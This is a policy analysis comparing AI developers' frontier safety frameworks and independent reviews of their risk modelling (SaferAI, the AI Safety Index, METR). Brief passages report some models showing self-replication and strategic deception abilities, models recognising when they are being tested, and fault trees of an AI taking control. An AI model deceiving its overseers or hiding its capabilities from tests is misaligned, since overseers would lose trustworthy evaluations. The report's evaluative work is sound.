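NVIDIA recognises that its catalogue of known hazards is not enough for frontier models and calls for stress tests against extreme but plausible scenarios. It names cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as possible hazards. METR notes that NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular domains instead of only catastrophic ones. This probably explains why the score suits a stock-counting camera better than a model that could help build a weapon. NVIDIA says it records its evaluation results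 in model cards, but the framework contains no assessment of a real model.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's environment, threat and capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. The framework takes its sequence of work from ISO 31000 and adds one stage for setting thresholds and another for governance. The ISO sequence doesn't include a technique for estimating likelihood.

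The analysis is the more original part. It combines three things: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable harm. A fault tree would join them with an AND gate. For example, a model that can find flaws in industrial software poses little risk on an isolated computer used only by trusted engineers, but more if criminals can reach it through a public service.

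Red lines mark risks that the developers consider intolerable, and yellow lines give early warning. The lines create three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must halt the development or deployment of a model in the red zone.

In a technical report the same month, the laboratory applied the scheme to models from several companies. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models fell in it for self-replication and strategic deception. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said that firmer conclusions would require detailed threat modelling.

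The tests mainly measured capability, the third of the framework's three elements. Judging the other two, the environment and the threat source, would require evidence about actual deployments and attackers. The zones are therefore closer to the capability levels of OpenAI and Google DeepMind than the three-part analysis suggests. An updated edition of the assessment in February 2026 made the cyber scenarios harder and examined how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. The green ratings from July 2025 are of little use for judging current models, whose cyber abilities are far greater.

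## Independent reviews of developers' risk modelling

Several groups outside the AI companies have compared developers' safety frameworks. Some have also scored how well each developer identifies and analyses risk, and the scores are low. In the most detailed review, Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, and no developer's framework gave a probability and severity for its scenarios. But the reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so a low score can mean that a developer did little analysis or that it did not publish it.

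### The techniques recommended in 2023

Koessler and Schuett (2023) provided an early yardstick in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started with the IEC 31010 catalogue and added techniques popular in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They then removed techniques that apply only to business risks or that engineers devised for hardware, which left ten.

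They first asked companies to look at what other industries already do. They also wanted companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before deploying it, combine several techniques, and make sure the results affect decisions. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 98% agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

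The last column of the table draws on the later reviews described below. Those reviewers mostly looked for results, such as a published scenario, and did not check the ten techniques one by one, so "none reported" is only weak evidence that nobody used that technique.

| Technique | Recommendation | Use found by later reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy (a structured list of kinds of risk) | strong | simple versions: most frameworks cover two to four areas of risk |
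| Delphi | strong | none reported, though Meta holds workshops with experts |
| Risk matrix | strong | partial: Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms in words |
| Scenario analysis | standard | Meta for each catastrophic outcome, xAI for biological and chemical weapons |
| Causal mapping (drawing how events lead to one another) | standard | partial: Meta says it maps causal pathways |
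| Fishbone diagram (working back from a risk by repeatedly asking why) | standard | none reported |
| Bow tie | standard | none reported |
| Cross-impact analysis (estimating how one event changes the chance of others) | mild | none reported |
| STPA | mild | none reported |
| Checklist | mild | none reported |

The lack of any reported Delphi study matters most, because a developer without failure statistics has few other ways to obtain a defensible probability.

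Koessler and Schuett left out fault trees and event trees. They thought these might be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve technical, economic and political events that affect one another, but that variations could be very useful. By then, researchers had already drawn fault trees of a superintelligent AI taking control. The objection that such trees are too simple is reasonable for a question that large, but much weaker for a narrow one, such as whether one way of disguising a harmful request could get past both refusal training and an output filter.

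### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, which built the quantified models of cyberattacks, also rates developers. It began in 2024 with grades out of 5. By July 2025 it was scoring them in percentages on 65 criteria, and Anthropic came first with 35%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

The fullest account is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025). It applies 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately with important gaps, and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, with the four areas weighted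 equally. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The results on risk modelling and quantification are more informative than the totals.

| What the team looked for | Best score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Meta, 41% | xAI 31%, the rest 4–29% |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 10% | 0–10% |
| A stated risk tolerance | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all the rest below 10% |
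| A tolerance combining probability and severity | 10% | 10% or less |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | 10% or less |
| Reasons why the thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%, six at 10% or less |

A hypothetical tolerance of the kind in the fourth row is "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people". OpenAI and xAI had each quantified the severity of the harms they wanted to prevent, but neither gave the probability it would accept. An analyst who calculated a probability from a fault tree would therefore have had no stated limit to compare it with.

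Meta received its 41% for listing threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome. xAI received its 31% for describing five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its model should withhold help. Both companies describe pathways to harm without giving their likelihoods, so even the best scores are for only the first half of risk modelling.

Anthropic's overall lead came from its scores for risk treatment and governance. On risk identification and risk analysis alone, OpenAI leads with an average of 30%, followed by Meta with 25% and Anthropic with 23.5%. Google DeepMind and xAI tie at 21.5%.

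Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any developer had adopted for each criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four parts. A developer could follow a competitor's example in appointing a risk officer or setting up an audit committee, but it would find little in other developers' practices to help it show that its safeguards keep risk below a stated level.

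The scores apply to the 2025 frameworks, some of which have changed since. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that the team assessed. Meta's April 2026 framework gives example limits for refusals under attack, which would probably earn Meta more than 10% for numerical safeguard targets. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than risk modelling. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, which contain 37 indicators in total. The experts could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain.

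The "risk assessment" domain has no indicator for risk modelling. Its six indicators cover tests of dangerous capabilities, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities, uplift trials with people, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting weaknesses. Risk modelling comes under the "safety frameworks" domain, which uses indicators developed by SaferAI. A company could therefore get a good grade for risk assessment without having worked out how its models might lead to harm.

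The table compares the two reviews for the five companies that appear in both and have a published framework.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues: identification | Stelling and colleagues: analysis and evaluation | Index: risk assessment | Index: safety framework | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | C+ | C | C |
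| Meta | 23% | 27% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | D- | D | F |

Google DeepMind and xAI have identical scores in the second and third columns but very different scores in the fourth. xAI had described one pathway clearly, but an Index reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing. The grades are compatible because a company can describe a danger well and still test for it badly.

According to the institute's evidence sheets, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both base their thresholds on pathways to severe harm but do not specify how they identify those pathways. Meta describes a process in which experts meet to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and the company then designs tests for them. Anthropic requires threat modelling in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

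The panel also found that no company had run an uplift trial with people on the flagship model that the Index assessed. This is a serious gap for quantifying risk, because without such trials assessors usually have to guess from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker. Another complaint was that companies do not discuss how they chose which risks to assess.

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C for risk assessment, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D and xAI an F. All four grades have since risen, while Anthropic's has stayed at C+. Given what the domain covers, the higher grades reflect better testing and outside scrutiny and are little evidence of better risk modelling.

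### Two reviews without scores

In its December 2025 comparison, METR counted the elements in the twelve frameworks but did not grade them. It found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, plans for drawing out a model's full abilities in seven, and conditions for halting development in eight. METR did not include risk modelling among the nine elements it counted, although it explained that threat models inform the thresholds. The frameworks most often cover the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

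METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 0% for internal audit, so a count like METR's can make practice look more uniform than it is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, is a review of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the review, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk management remains voluntary. It highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting as useful practices, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains, the review makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't prescribe a technique for developers.

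Two findings in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) bear directly on risk models. AI models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so the tests that risk models rely on could miss dangerous capabilities. Developers are also adopting defence in depth, meaning several layers of safeguards. A risk model then has to cover the weaknesses those layers share.

### How far to trust the scores

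Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality. They call NVIDIA's hazard scoring sophisticated, while noting that NVIDIA does not seem to connect it to any scenarios. But the formula can rank wrong shop opening hours above an epidemic, a flaw that a reviewer who only looks for a scoring method will miss.

Companies may also fail to follow their own frameworks. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a cautious company may do more than it promises. California's fines for breaking a framework also encourage vague wording. Stelling and colleagues reply that this liability is what makes a framework useful to outsiders.

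The Index's grade for safety frameworks is a poor measure of the documents themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- although neither has published a framework. Reviewers gave them some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams, which may be fair as a judgement of the companies.

SaferAI both promotes quantitative risk modelling and rates companies on it, which puts it in an awkward position. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* presents the ratings as part of its case for quantitative modelling. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. G42's scores for identification (17%) and analysis (18%) are close to the medians, so any benefit to G42 is mostly in its other scores.

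The preference for numbers probably explains little of the overall result, because the median for governance, where a company can do well without probabilities, was only 20%. The team has also published its reasoning and quotations for all 780 scores, so sceptics can recalculate the results without the criteria on quantification. A stronger objection is that there is not yet an agreed way to do what the criteria require. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, write that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

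The reviewers are not fully independent of one another either. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. SaferAI staff and Robert Trager, one of the seven Index experts, helped write *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). When two reviews agree that risk modelling is weak, their agreement therefore counts for somewhat less than two independent findings would.

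These reviews draw little on developers' own views. Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but its questions were more about topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing than about risk modelling.

### What Model Reports could contain

Public silence is weak evidence about private work. Suppose that half of all developers have built a quantified risk model and that only 20% of those would publish it. Among the developers that have published nothing, the share with such a model is still

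(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

If 80% would publish, the share falls to 17%. An outsider can therefore conclude less from a missing risk model when companies are reluctant to publish one, and security concerns and legal liability both discourage publication.

Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for the EU Code and state laws in addition to its main policy. Under this framework, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on "the scale and probability of harm". Stelling and colleagues left the framework out because they considered the main policy more comprehensive. Even the framework only describes a process, and the results would be in the Model Report that the Code requires.

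Developers send the full report to the AI Office, not the public. A developer that scored close to zero in every public review could have sent the office a full Bayesian network for cyber offence, or only a page of prose rating the risk "moderate". Mistral, which received an F in the Index, signed the Code and would have to send the office a full report for any model with systemic risk.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can learn more when they see internal versions, but a company has to agree to share them. The AI Office does not need such agreement, and it could publish how many Model Reports contain branching pathways, numerical probabilities or formal expert elicitation, without naming companies or revealing how an attack would work.
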